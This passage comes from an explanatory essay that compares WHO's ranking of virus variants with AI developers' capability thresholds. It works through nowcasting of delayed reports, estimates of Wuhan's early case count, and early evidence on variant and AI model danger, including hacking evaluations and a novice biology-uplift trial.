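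| Can the rank fall? | The company can revise its thresholds, but promises to keep its existing weapons safeguards at least as strong | A provisional rank can change after more testing | Further review can find that a model which raised an alert hasn't reached the level |

The companies' thresholds are hard to compare even when they cover the same subject. "Critical" is the upper of OpenAI's two levels, but Google DeepMind uses the word for every level. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of its framework and into other policies. An unusually persuasive model could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but have no rank in OpenAI's framework.

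Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was closer to WHO's ladder. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it replaced this with separate lists of what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It said it could not commit to following the industry list unilaterally, because a developer that paused might let less careful ones set the pace.

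Anthropic also concedes that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Some of its definitions are fairly exact, though. It will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. The policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. WHO also revises its definitions, but Anthropic, unlike WHO, makes what it classifies.

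OpenAI provided the clearest example of how a high rank can restrict a developer's work. In August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level partly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. The company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began to monitor the model wherever it could act through tools.

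Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training on the company's latest models, with its largest planned training run of that kind still on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The attack on Hugging Face the month before, which didn't involve Astra, had prompted part of this response, so Astra's rank doesn't account for all of it. The response was still much more forceful than any of WHO's categories requires.

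### Ranking a model and a scam

WHO's criteria need some translation to apply to AI. A genetic change corresponds to a change in what a model or technique can do, and a growth advantage to a rising share of use. Strain on hospitals corresponds to strain on the people who repair computers or investigate fraud, and a weaker vaccine to a defence that has stopped working.

In August, OpenAI's tests predicted a serious change in Astra's properties, but nobody outside the company was using it. WHO's rules require at least some sign of spread, so Astra would have had no rank on the day OpenAI began to pause work on it. By October the public was using the model as GPT-6 Astra, and its share of use had obviously risen from zero in many countries. The category "of interest" also requires a matching rise in harm or some other sign of emerging risk. No public source counts attacks for each model, so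 a strict analyst would put Astra in the category "under monitoring".

Under ECDC's grid, by contrast, Astra would have been "of interest" before its release, which triggers a risk assessment. The evidence of a change in properties was low to moderate, analysts could predict that people would adopt the model, and an effect on cyberattacks was possible. This seems much closer to the right result. Astra still wouldn't have been "of concern", because "cannot rule out" falls well short of moderate confidence. OpenAI took its strictest measures anyway, which is defensible because a model, unlike a virus, can be held back for more tests.

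For distress scams with cloned voices, the change in properties is well established, since the listening tests showed how easily a clone passes for the real person. Evidence of growth is much weaker. Callers have begun to imitate more kinds of people, but the FBI's loss figure covers only one year, so it can't show a trend. The technique belongs under monitoring on both scales. Police in each country would collect the scripts and share them.

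A type of scam call in which AI impersonates a relative would move up to "of interest" if its share of scams rose in at least two countries while total losses from fraud also grew. It would reach the top category if, for example, ordinary protections such as calling the relative back stopped working. Millions of people could receive such calls while those protections still worked, just as XFG infected people worldwide without becoming a variant of interest.

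### Should everyone use one scale?

A minister who hears that one company's model is "High" and another's has triggered an "alert" can't tell which needs attention first. A common scale would help, and would make it obvious when a company had not assessed a kind of danger. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like, and recommends that third parties eventually judge developers' arguments.

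The labels could look more exact than they are. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High level for biology for not specifying whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. Those thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000, so two honest evaluators could agree on every test result and still choose different ranks. A shared definition of "High" would have to specify the percentage of novices, and each rank should come with a separate statement of confidence, as PJ.2.1's did.

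Stigma would work differently for AI than for pathogens. A high rank on an open-weight model could stigmatize thousands of harmless copies and still fail to cover the one copy whose safeguards someone had removed. WHO faced a similar problem with Omicron's descendants and ranked them separately, which should work here too. But some people would welcome a bad label. A company may be pleased to have its model officially listed as the world's most capable at hacking, and a criminal could use the same list to choose a model. This is a reason to publish the rank and the required safeguards but keep the detailed test results confidential.

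The most serious problem is pressure on whoever assigns the ranks. WHO takes advice on variants from outside scientists, who lose nothing when a virus moves up a category, and it was still accused of acting politically over a single Greek letter. AI developers rank their own products, and a high rank can stop their most valuable work for weeks. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Such an adjustment would reduce the required protection without making the model any less dangerous.

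An outside body should therefore assign a separate rank for each kind of danger, and should have to explain publicly why it lowered any of them. Developers could keep their own more detailed thresholds for internal decisions. The outside body would also need access to models before release. Otherwise, its first evidence would come from models already in use, and it would assign ranks as late as WHO would have for Astra.

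## Estimating the present from late and partial reports

An agency that ranks a variant needs to know whether cases are rising now, but the most recent figures are always the least complete. A death on Monday may not reach the national statistics until Friday or the following month. A chart of deaths by date therefore tends to end in a fall, even when deaths are rising. In England's first COVID-19 wave, deaths peaked on 9 April 2020, and reports of them peaked 13 days later. Seaman, Samartsidis and colleagues (2022), in *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region*, show this apparent fall in the data available on 29 June. In the week up to 25 June, 50 to 100 people had died each day, but the figures for 27, 28 and 29 June were 12, 9 and 0.

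In nowcasting, epidemiologists use the reports that have arrived so far to estimate how many events have already happened. They do this rather than leave out the latest days because those are the days officials most want to see.

### The reporting triangle

To make this estimate, an agency records when each event happened and when the report arrived. The table below uses invented data to show what an agency might know on 29 June. It covers only Mondays, and in this example, every report arrives within three weeks.

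| Date of event | Reported within a week | Reported in second week | Reported in third week | Total so far | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 8 June | 108 | 54 | 18 | 180 | 180 |
| 15 June | 126 | 63 | not yet known | 189 | 210 |
| 22 June | 120 | not yet known | not yet known | 120 | 200 |

Epidemiologists call this a reporting triangle because the unknown cells fill its bottom right corner. The rows for 1 and 8 June are complete. Together they have 380 events, of which 228, or 60%, reached the agency within a week, and 90% within two weeks. The agency divides each incomplete total by the share it expects to have received:

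120 / 0.60 = 200

189 / 0.90 = 210

The raw totals fell by 37% between 15 and 22 June, but the corrected totals fell by only 5%. Insurers developed this kind of correction to estimate claims that had not yet reached them. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer health agencies free software for making it. Many agencies still publish uncorrected figures or omit the most recent days.

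The correction works only if reports keep arriving at the usual speed. Suppose staff holidays reduce the share of reports that arrives within a week from 60% to 40%. The 120 reports would then mean 300 events, but an agency that still divides by 0.60 will announce 200. If a new computer system instead raises the share to 80%, the same 120 reports would mean 150 events, and the agency's figure would be a third too high. An agency can't tell from the latest row alone whether fewer events happened or the reports slowed down.

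Seaman and colleagues faced this problem in the English data. By Monday 29 June, they had reports of nine deaths that had occurred the previous Saturday among people aged 75 or over. On average, 60% of deaths in this age group were reported to the authorities within two days, so the simple correction gives 9 / 0.60 = 15 deaths. But fewer reports arrived on Sundays and Mondays, and this weekend slowdown had become much stronger since March. Their full model allowed for the day of the week and assumed that deaths change smoothly from day to day. It estimated 63 deaths, with a 95% interval of roughly 45 to 90.

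Six weeks later, the counts were nearly complete for the last 21 days the model had estimated, and its intervals contained the final count on 19 of those days. The smoothness assumption helped here, but it would also make the model slower to detect a sudden change.

### How close nowcasts come

New York City's health department began nowcasting COVID-19 in March 2020. Every Monday it estimated how many people were diagnosed on each of the previous seven days. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* (Greene, McGough and colleagues, 2021) compared these estimates with the counts available at the end of June, and tested other settings to see which would have worked best. The table gives the results for weekdays, when the city averaged 2,914 cases a day.

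| | Settings used at the time | Best settings found later |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in cases per day | 338 | 183 |
| Days on which the 95% interval contained the final count | 20% | 82% |

The estimates were good enough to be useful, with an average error of about 12% at the time and 6% with the better settings. The department's 95% intervals were far too narrow. They missed the final count on four days in five, when they should have missed it on one day in 20.

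The main cause was a default setting in the software, which assumed that daily cases follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of 2,914 cases, that distribution has a standard deviation of √2,914, or about 54, so a day with 200 extra cases would be nearly impossible. Real case counts varied much more. A negative binomial distribution, which allows for extra variation, gave much wider intervals. But the researchers chose the better settings after seeing the final counts, so the department would probably have done somewhat worse than 183 and 82% if it had tried to pick good settings in March.

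Some errors came from faulty data rather than from the statistical methods. One week's neighbourhood estimates were wrong because a commercial laboratory had entered its own address as the home address of every patient in a batch of reports.

In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) tested nowcasts under real conditions, with rules published in advance. They collected daily estimates from eight teams between November 2021 and April 2022. Most teams removed about 80% of the error in the uncorrected figures, but nearly all made their uncertainty intervals too narrow. One reason is that most ignored reports delayed by more than about 40 days, although more than 3% of hospitalisations were still missing after 70 days.

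The two teams with the most realistic intervals based them on the errors in their own past nowcasts. One of these methods is little more than the division shown above. Johnson and colleagues later fixed a bug in it and tested their version on the German data, counting only reports that arrived within 40 days. Its 95% intervals contained the final count 96% of the time. A simple correction with realistic margins of error can therefore be quite reliable.

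The German nowcasts failed when reporting suddenly changed. In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports, so most of the estimates for the state were too low. Officials most need the numbers during the kind of emergency that slows reporting. One team predicted hospitalisations from confirmed cases so that it wouldn't rely only on past reporting delays. Its estimates became too high in January 2022 because Omicron sent a smaller share of infected people to hospital than Delta had.

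Germany's legal rules tied restrictions to the first published hospitalisation figure rather than to a nowcast, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 people. In Saxony that figure typically included less than half of the hospitalisations eventually counted towards it, while in Bremen it included more than three quarters. A first figure of 3 therefore meant a final figure above 6 in Saxony but below 4 in Bremen. A fixed number is easier to write into law, but using this one meant that Saxony reached each threshold at a much higher final rate than Bremen did.

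### Estimating Wuhan's cases from travellers

Nowcasting can only account for reports that will eventually arrive. In January 2020, laboratories had tested very few people in Wuhan, and many patients would never appear in the official count. In *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) estimated the number of cases without relying on Wuhan's own tests.

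By 16 January, Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases. Thailand had found two more in travellers from the city, and Japan had found one. Researchers at Imperial College London asked how many cases Wuhan must have had for three to turn up abroad.

About 3,301 passengers a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served a catchment of 19 million people. The researchers assumed that ten days pass on average between infection and detection, including five or six days before symptoms start. Anyone who flew abroad during those ten days could become a case there. The chance that a given case would turn up abroad was therefore:

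(3,301 / 19,000,000) × 10 = 0.0017, or about 1 in 576

Each case found abroad stood for about 576 cases in total, so three implied roughly 1,700. The published estimate was 1,723 people with symptoms by 12 January, with a 95% interval of 427 to 4,471. The interval is so wide because three is a very small number, and one traveller more or fewer makes a large difference. The researchers also changed their assumptions one at a time:

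| Change | Estimated cases |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,723 |
| Airport serves only the city's 11 million people | 996 |
| Detection takes 8 days instead of 10 | 2,155 |
| Two cases abroad instead of three | 1,149 |
| Four cases abroad instead of three | 2,298 |

None of these changes brings the estimate close to 41. The lowest bound of any interval, 190, was still more than four times the 44 cases confirmed worldwide.

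Other assumptions could have made the estimate too low or too high. The true number would be higher if some infected travellers had returned to Wuhan before anyone noticed they were ill. It would be lower if some people had travelled abroad for treatment, because infected people would then have been more likely to fly than others. The estimate also covered only people ill enough to need hospital care, since those were the cases other countries had found.

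The estimate was uncertain, but the researchers still used it to recommend testing everyone in hospital with pneumonia in the Wuhan area, whether or not they had a link to the seafood market that officials suspected was the source. They also warned against ruling out sustained spread between people. Three days later, Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading from person to person.

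### Later estimates, and how they held up

By 18 January, seven cases were known outside mainland China. If each represented 576 cases, the total was about 4,000. The Imperial team's second report, also titled *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), gave that estimate with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. It cautioned that the outbreak had not necessarily doubled in six days, because delays in finding and confirming the earlier cases abroad could explain some of the increase.

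Researchers in Hong Kong also worked from exported cases, but combined them with a model of how the virus spreads. Leung and Wu (2020), in *Real-time nowcast and forecast on the extent of the Wuhan CoV outbreak*, estimated on 27 January that 43,590 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by 25 January. Four days later, Wu, Leung and Leung (2020), in *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread*, put the number for the same date at 75,815, which was 74% higher, with an interval of 37,304 to 130,330. The intervals of the two estimates overlapped, so the results don't contradict each other, but the difference shows how much the estimate depended on the model.

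These numbers differ so much from Imperial's partly because they count different things. With the 6.4-day doubling time estimated in the later Hong Kong paper, Imperial's 4,000 cases would have grown to about 8,500 by 25 January. The Hong Kong researchers counted infections, including mild ones. Their earlier estimate of 43,590 infections included only 25,630 people who already had symptoms. Wu and colleagues add that many infected people would never need a doctor, so infections should far outnumber confirmed cases.

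Imperial's estimates agreed well with later data. China's disease-control agency later sorted 44,672 confirmed cases by the date symptoms began, and found that 757 people had fallen ill by 10 January and 6,174 by 20 January. If cases grew by a constant percentage each day between those dates, there were about 1,150 by 12 January and 4,060 by 18 January, compared with Imperial's estimates of 1,723 and 4,000. The close agreement is partly luck, because the agency's figures cover all of China and include milder cases but leave out the many people who were never tested.

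The Hong Kong estimates are harder to check because no one measured how many people in Wuhan had caught the virus by 25 January. A survey in April found antibodies in about 4.4% of the city's residents. That implies nearly 500,000 infections over the whole outbreak, roughly ten times the number of confirmed cases. The survey supports the researchers' view that official counts missed most infections, but it can't show whether 43,590 or 75,815 was closer to the true number in late January.

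### Correcting AI incident counts

AI incidents also reach databases late, and the delay depends on the type of incident. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used for their phases of AI harm, reports of self-driving-car incidents had a mean delay of 170 days. Reports of deepfakes since 2021 had a mean delay of 17 days and a median of one day. A few very late reports raise both means. The curve the researchers fitted to the self-driving-car delays has a median of about 17 days, but some reports take years. A monitor should therefore estimate the delay separately for each type of incident.

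For deepfakes, the researchers correct the last four months of data and multiply the latest month's count by up to five. With a multiplier of five, three reports give an estimate of 15 incidents, and a fourth report raises it to 20. New York had thousands of cases a day, so no single report made a difference to its corrected counts, but most types of AI incident are too rare for that. A monitor could combine several months of reports, but would then notice changes later.

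The delay for recent deepfakes may also look shorter than it is because some late reports haven't arrived yet. Some incidents from before 2019 entered the database years after they happened. An incident from the summer of 2025 that takes three years to come to light isn't in the data yet, so it can't lengthen the measured delay. The researchers calculate that 97.7% of deepfake incidents since 2021 appear within four months, but this counts only incidents found so far. A monitor could avoid this problem by measuring delays only for incidents old enough that nearly all the late reports should have arrived, as in the complete rows of the reporting triangle.

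New reporting laws could cause a larger error. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, and 40 of them normally enter a database within a month. An analyst divides 40 by 0.4 and correctly estimates 100. Then a law sets a short reporting deadline, and 80 incidents enter the database within a month. If the analyst still divides by 0.4, the estimate rises to 200, and the law appears to have doubled the number of incidents. Abraham and colleagues leave changing delays to future work. In the meantime, databases could record how each report arrived, so that analysts can estimate delays separately for compulsory reports and news stories.

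Even a perfect nowcast would predict only what the database will eventually contain. Gallup's survey found that most scams never reach federal authorities, and estimating those requires a method closer to the Wuhan method.

### Who could play the travellers' part?

The Wuhan estimate worked because other countries were looking for the disease in travellers and the researchers knew roughly what share of people travelled. They also had to assume that infected people were about as likely to fly as anyone else. An equivalent for AI misuse would be a group of people or companies that investigators watch closely, that makes up a known share of all potential targets, and that criminals target about as often as the rest.

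Self-driving cars come close to meeting these conditions. An analyst could take the collision rate from California's mandatory reports and apply it to miles driven elsewhere, if the cars and roads are similar. Choosing a rate to apply is harder for deliberate misuse.

The cases an AI developer finds are a poor basis for estimating misuse elsewhere, because criminals who expect the developer to watch them can avoid its services. If they do, scaling up from the cases found by a developer that monitors its users well would give an estimate that is too low by an unknown amount. Estimates of the Wuhan outbreak based on air travellers would have had the same problem if infected people had deliberately avoided the airport.

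A bank might work better for fraud with cloned voices, because criminals often don't know which bank a victim uses before they call. Suppose a bank holds 5% of a country's personal accounts and investigates every case in which a customer was tricked into sending money. If it confirms 30 frauds with cloned voices in a year, the national estimate is:

30 / 0.05 = 600

The 95% interval, accounting only for chance, is about 400 to 860. This calculation needs no detection window, because customers remain with the bank instead of passing through an airport. The main difficulty is getting victims to report the fraud. Britain reduced this difficulty in October 2024 by requiring banks to refund most victims of this type of fraud, which gives them a strong reason to come forward.

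The bank would still miss people who paid in cash or gift cards. It would also need to confirm that the voice was artificial, which victims often can't tell. Thai doctors could test a traveller for the virus, but a bank usually has no recording of the call. It could ask a random group of customers for permission to record suspicious calls, then have specialists examine the recordings. The result would be uncertain, like Imperial's first estimate, but it could still show whether the official count was missing half the cases or nearly all of them.

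### Models that nobody has tested

Nowcasting can't tell evaluators how capable an untested model is. When incident reports are late, the incidents have already happened, and analysts can check their estimates once the remaining reports arrive. An untested model has no delayed results to wait for, so until someone tests it, an evaluator can only project from earlier models. That projection is a forecast even if the new model already exists inside a company.

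Such forecasts depend heavily on which trend the evaluator chooses. The AI Security Institute gives two doubling times for the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete: 4.7 months with a small token budget and about 2.9 months with a large one. Over a year, that length would grow about 6-fold with the small budget and 18-fold with the large one. Combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index may give a steadier trend, but only for overall ability.

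Evaluators could nowcast the number of dangerous models from a table that lists models by release date and by the date when a test first showed that each had crossed a set threshold. If testers usually identify half of such models within three months of release, and they have found four among those released three months ago, about eight of that group have probably crossed the threshold. Evaluators would still have to test the remaining models to find the other four. The estimate could also be badly wrong if they had recently started testing the most suspicious models first, because they would then find dangerous models sooner than before.

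## Judging danger before the outcomes are known

A nowcast can show how many people have caught a new variant, but not how many of them will die. Researchers usually learn a variant's genetic sequence first, then its growth advantage, then its ability to escape antibodies. Severity, the chance that an infection leads to hospital care or death, comes last, although it's usually what officials most want to know.

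A laboratory can sequence a virus from a single swab within days. Omicron's spike protein had 26 to 32 mutations, and scientists had already linked some of them to antibody escape or faster spread. Those links were a reason to investigate, but mutations can have different effects in combination. Growth advantage takes longer to measure because analysts have to track the variant's share of infections over several weeks.

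Laboratories test for antibody escape by mixing blood serum from vaccinated or recovered people with virus they have grown, or with a harmless virus built to carry the same spike protein. The first such results for Omicron came out on 7 December 2021, 13 days after South Africa reported the variant to WHO.

Severity takes longest to assess because patients need time to become seriously ill. For Alpha, the average delays that Ward and colleagues measured add up to about 26 days from infection to death, not counting reporting delays.

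### Reading growth from a changing share

Suppose a new variant's cases triple every week while its rival's grow by half. The number of new-variant cases for each rival case, known as the odds, then doubles every week. Because the odds are multiplied by the same number each week, their logarithm rises in a straight line, and the slope of that line measures the growth advantage. For a variant with a share *p* of infections, the log-odds are:

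ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The partial PCR failure that had marked Alpha also marked Omicron, so laboratories could again count probable cases without sequencing them. Wolter, Jassat and colleagues used this marker in South Africa in *Early assessment of the clinical severity of the SARS-CoV-2 omicron variant* (2022). All 30 samples with the marker for which they had genomes were Omicron.

At the start of October 2021, the marker appeared in 2 of 63 positive tests (3.2%). Nine weeks later it appeared in 21,978 of 22,455 (97.9%). These two points are enough for a rough slope:

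ln(2 / 61) = −3.42

ln(21,978 / 477) = 3.83

(3.83 + 3.42) / 9 = 0.81 per week

Since e^0.81 is about 2.2, the number of Omicron cases for each other case multiplied by roughly 2.2 every week.

This estimate is probably too low, because the two early cases may not have been Omicron. The marker sometimes appears in other variants, and South African laboratories found only one Omicron genome among 733 in all of October. The marker's share began to rise only in the week starting 24 October. If it was still 3.2% that week, the same climb took five weeks, and the weekly multiplier was about 4.3. An estimate from two points depends heavily on whether the first point measures the new variant.

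A growth advantage also doesn't show why one variant is spreading faster than another. The faster one may pass more easily between people, or it may infect people who are immune to the other. In January 2022 WHO still couldn't say how much each of these contributed to Omicron's spread.

The marker soon became less reliable. WHO's *Enhancing response to Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2022) warned that BA.2, an Omicron lineage without the marker, was becoming more common in Denmark, India and the United Kingdom. A laboratory that relied on the marker would have recorded BA.2 cases as non-Omicron.

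### Why early estimates of severity mislead

Suppose a variant kills 1% of the people it infects, 26 days after infection, and infections double every week. In 26 days, total infections grow about 13-fold. Dividing the deaths so far by the infections so far therefore gives about 0.08%, which makes the variant look 13 times less deadly than it is. Wolter and colleagues reduced this error by leaving out patients who had tested positive less than three weeks before.

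The first people to catch a variant are often young, perhaps because they meet more people. In the South African data, 6.2% of probable Omicron cases were aged 60 or over, compared with 15.9% of other cases. Hospital admission rates were 2.4% for Omicron and 12.8% for other variants. Age strongly affects an individual's risk, but it explains little of this difference. If people above and below 60 had been admitted at the study's overall rates for their age groups, the younger mix of Omicron cases would have lowered admissions only from about 3.8% of cases to 3.3%.

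Existing immunity is harder to allow for. Two variants might each send 10% of people to hospital on their first infection and 2% on a later one. One infects only people without immunity, so 10% of its cases go to hospital. The other escapes antibodies, and half its cases are reinfections, so 6% go to hospital. The second variant looks 40% milder even though it is just as dangerous to any given person. A country whose people have little immunity would badly underestimate the danger if it relied on the lower figure.

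Researchers could correct for this if they knew who had been infected before. By the time Omicron appeared, 60% to 70% of South Africans had evidence of an earlier infection, but laboratories had diagnosed fewer than one in ten cases in the first two waves.

### Alpha and Omicron

| | Alpha | Omicron |
|---|---|---|
| First known sample | 20 September 2020 | 9 November 2021 |
| Official warning about fast spread | 19 December 2020 (day 90) | 26 November 2021 (day 17) |
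| Early evidence on severity | 22 January 2021 (day 124) | Hospital data to 21 December 2021 (day 42) |

On 22 January 2021, when Alpha was already the dominant variant in England, the British government said there was some evidence that it was deadlier than earlier variants. The government's chief scientific adviser estimated that Alpha would kill 13 or 14 of every 1,000 infected men in their sixties, compared with 10 for earlier variants, and stressed how uncertain the estimate was.

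Dabrera, Allen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of mortality and hospital admissions associated with confirmed infection*, later linked 63,609 sequenced infections from the last three months of 2020 to hospital and death records. They calculated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly people in two groups reach an outcome. After they adjusted for differences such as age, sex and week of test, the hazard of hospital admission was 34% higher with Alpha than with the earlier virus (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% interval 1.07 to 1.66). Without the adjustments, the ratio was 1.07, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

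The researchers also matched 2,821 people who had Alpha with the same number of similar people who had the earlier virus. Hospitals admitted 76 people from the Alpha group and 55 from the other, an adjusted odds ratio of 1.39. The estimate is similar, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Deaths didn't fit the pattern, since 36 people with Alpha died in the matched groups and 40 with the earlier virus, a ratio of 0.9 with a rough 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.4. This is hard to reconcile with the 73% higher hazard of death that Ward and colleagues cite from another study. Matching may explain some of the difference, because it excluded 3,217 people with Alpha who had no match, and they were more often over 60. But the analysis of all the sequenced cases showed no significant difference in deaths either.

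Foxley-Marrable, D'Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *Combining viral genomics and clinical data to assess risk factors*, examined 929 hospital patients in Portsmouth, England, and found no significant link between the virus's genome and severe outcomes. They suggested that new variants do not make patients more severely ill. This seemed to contradict even the finding on admissions, but their study started with people already in hospital, so it couldn't show whether Alpha had put more people there.

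Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people infected with the earlier virus go to hospital, compared with 27 of every 1,000 infected with Alpha, roughly the difference that Dabrera and colleagues found. If about 39% of the hospital patients in each group then become severely ill, as in Portsmouth, a study of hospital patients will show no difference in severity between the variants. Yet out of every 1,000 infected people, about 10 become severely ill with Alpha and about 8 with the earlier virus. Both studies can therefore be right, but a health minister deciding how many beds to prepare needs the study that follows people from infection.

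With Omicron, officials acted much sooner. WHO ranked it as a variant of concern 17 days after the first known sample was taken. WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) cites the steep rise in cases, the speed at which the PCR marker was spreading and early signs of reinfection, but no evidence about severity. (Wolter and colleagues date the specimens behind South Africa's report to 14 November, five days after WHO's first confirmed case.)

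Wolter and colleagues found that people with probable Omicron had about 80% lower odds of hospital admission than people with other infections diagnosed in the same two months. They had no vaccination records for people who stayed out of hospital, so they couldn't adjust for vaccination. They also said they couldn't separate the effect of immunity from that of a milder virus.

Hussey, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the clinical severity of the Omicron variant in the Western Cape*, did adjust for vaccination and found a smaller reduction, with a 44% lower hazard of admission for Omicron than for Delta. They identified Delta using a different PCR marker, a delay in detecting one gene. In earlier tests, this marker had wrongly flagged about 10% of samples that weren't Delta. At that rate, it would have labelled about 168 of the 1,636 people in the study as Delta even if all of them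 had Omicron, and it labelled only 150. The error rate for Omicron may have been lower, but some of the "Delta" group probably had Omicron, which would make the two variants look more alike than they were.

### How a milder virus fills hospitals

In its brief of 21 January 2022, WHO accepted that Omicron carried a lower risk of severe disease and death, but still rated the overall risk as "very high". Omicron had reached 171 countries, and hospital and intensive care admissions were high in most of them.

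The number of people in hospital depends on both how many catch the virus and how likely each of them is to be admitted. If a new variant cuts the risk of admission by 44%, a 1.8-fold rise in infections cancels the benefit to hospitals, which takes six days if infections double every week. Growth at that rate cancels even an 80% reduction in 16 days. Faster spread also means that patients arrive at about the same time, when many nurses and doctors are ill too.

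An official who waited for severity data before responding to Omicron would have received reassuring news and still faced full hospital wards. Omicron's growth rate was the better early warning and was available sooner.

### Mythos Preview

Evidence about AI arrives in a different order from evidence about pathogens. Developers can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, so they often know its capabilities before it spreads, but real harm is detected later, if at all.

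On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. The company gave a few major technology firms access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software first, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

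Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguishes between finding a vulnerability (a weakness in software) and exploiting it (working out how to use it to break in), both of which an attacker needs to do.

The evidence on exploitation was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a version of its capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks.

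The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much less clear. In April, serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level, and in May they were 262% above it. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so companies were searching much harder. Disease surveillance has the same problem, because a country that triples its testing will find more cases even if infections stay level.

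Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE says that small open-weight models recognised several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A fair test would give the old and new models the same code and budget. Epoch AI found no public benchmark of this kind that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

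The review came out 65 days after the announcement, which is fast for a study of this breadth, but Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, two days before the review. The benchmarks and the count of vulnerabilities also didn't measure how much damage criminals would do with such a model. That damage would correspond to a disease's severity, and nobody could observe it because Anthropic kept the model away from criminals.

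### Do models help novices in a laboratory?

A controlled trial can measure something closer to real harm than a test score does, without waiting for an attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

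| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. This is strong evidence that a model can score well on biology benchmarks without making beginners capable in the laboratory.

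The trial is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so it could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A small effect on each step could matter to someone with more time than the trial's eight weeks.

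The paper appeared in February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Developers had released stronger models by then and have released several more since, so the result is a sound measurement of mid-2025 models but a poor guide to those of late 2026.

Computer-based trials are quicker to repeat than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices written questions, multiple-choice tests and coding tasks. Researchers could run a trial like this on each new model, but it can't show whether a participant would contaminate cells in a laboratory.

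### When to act, and what a false alarm costs

The case for acting before severity is known is that infections can multiply while officials wait for data. If infections double every week, an official who waits four weeks for hospital data will face 16 times as many. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion, and taking it now instead of in a month would save $10 billion if the variant turns out to be severe. The precaution is worth taking now if the chance that the variant is severe is above 10%.

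Britain acted on this reasoning on 19 December 2020, when it banned most Christmas gatherings in London and the south-east. The government had evidence that the Alpha variant spread faster, but none yet that it was deadlier. Later findings on hospital admissions made the decision look better, but it would have been reasonable without them.

An official who acts whenever the chance of severe disease is just over 10% will be wrong nearly nine times in ten. Each false alarm costs money, and people may take the next warning less seriously. If half ignore it, the precaution saves only $5 billion, and the chance of severe disease has to exceed 20% to justify it. False alarms can also discourage reporting. WHO gave the same warning about blanket travel bans in its January brief.

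Officials can limit these costs by starting with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as the extra sequencing and laboratory studies that WHO requested for Omicron.

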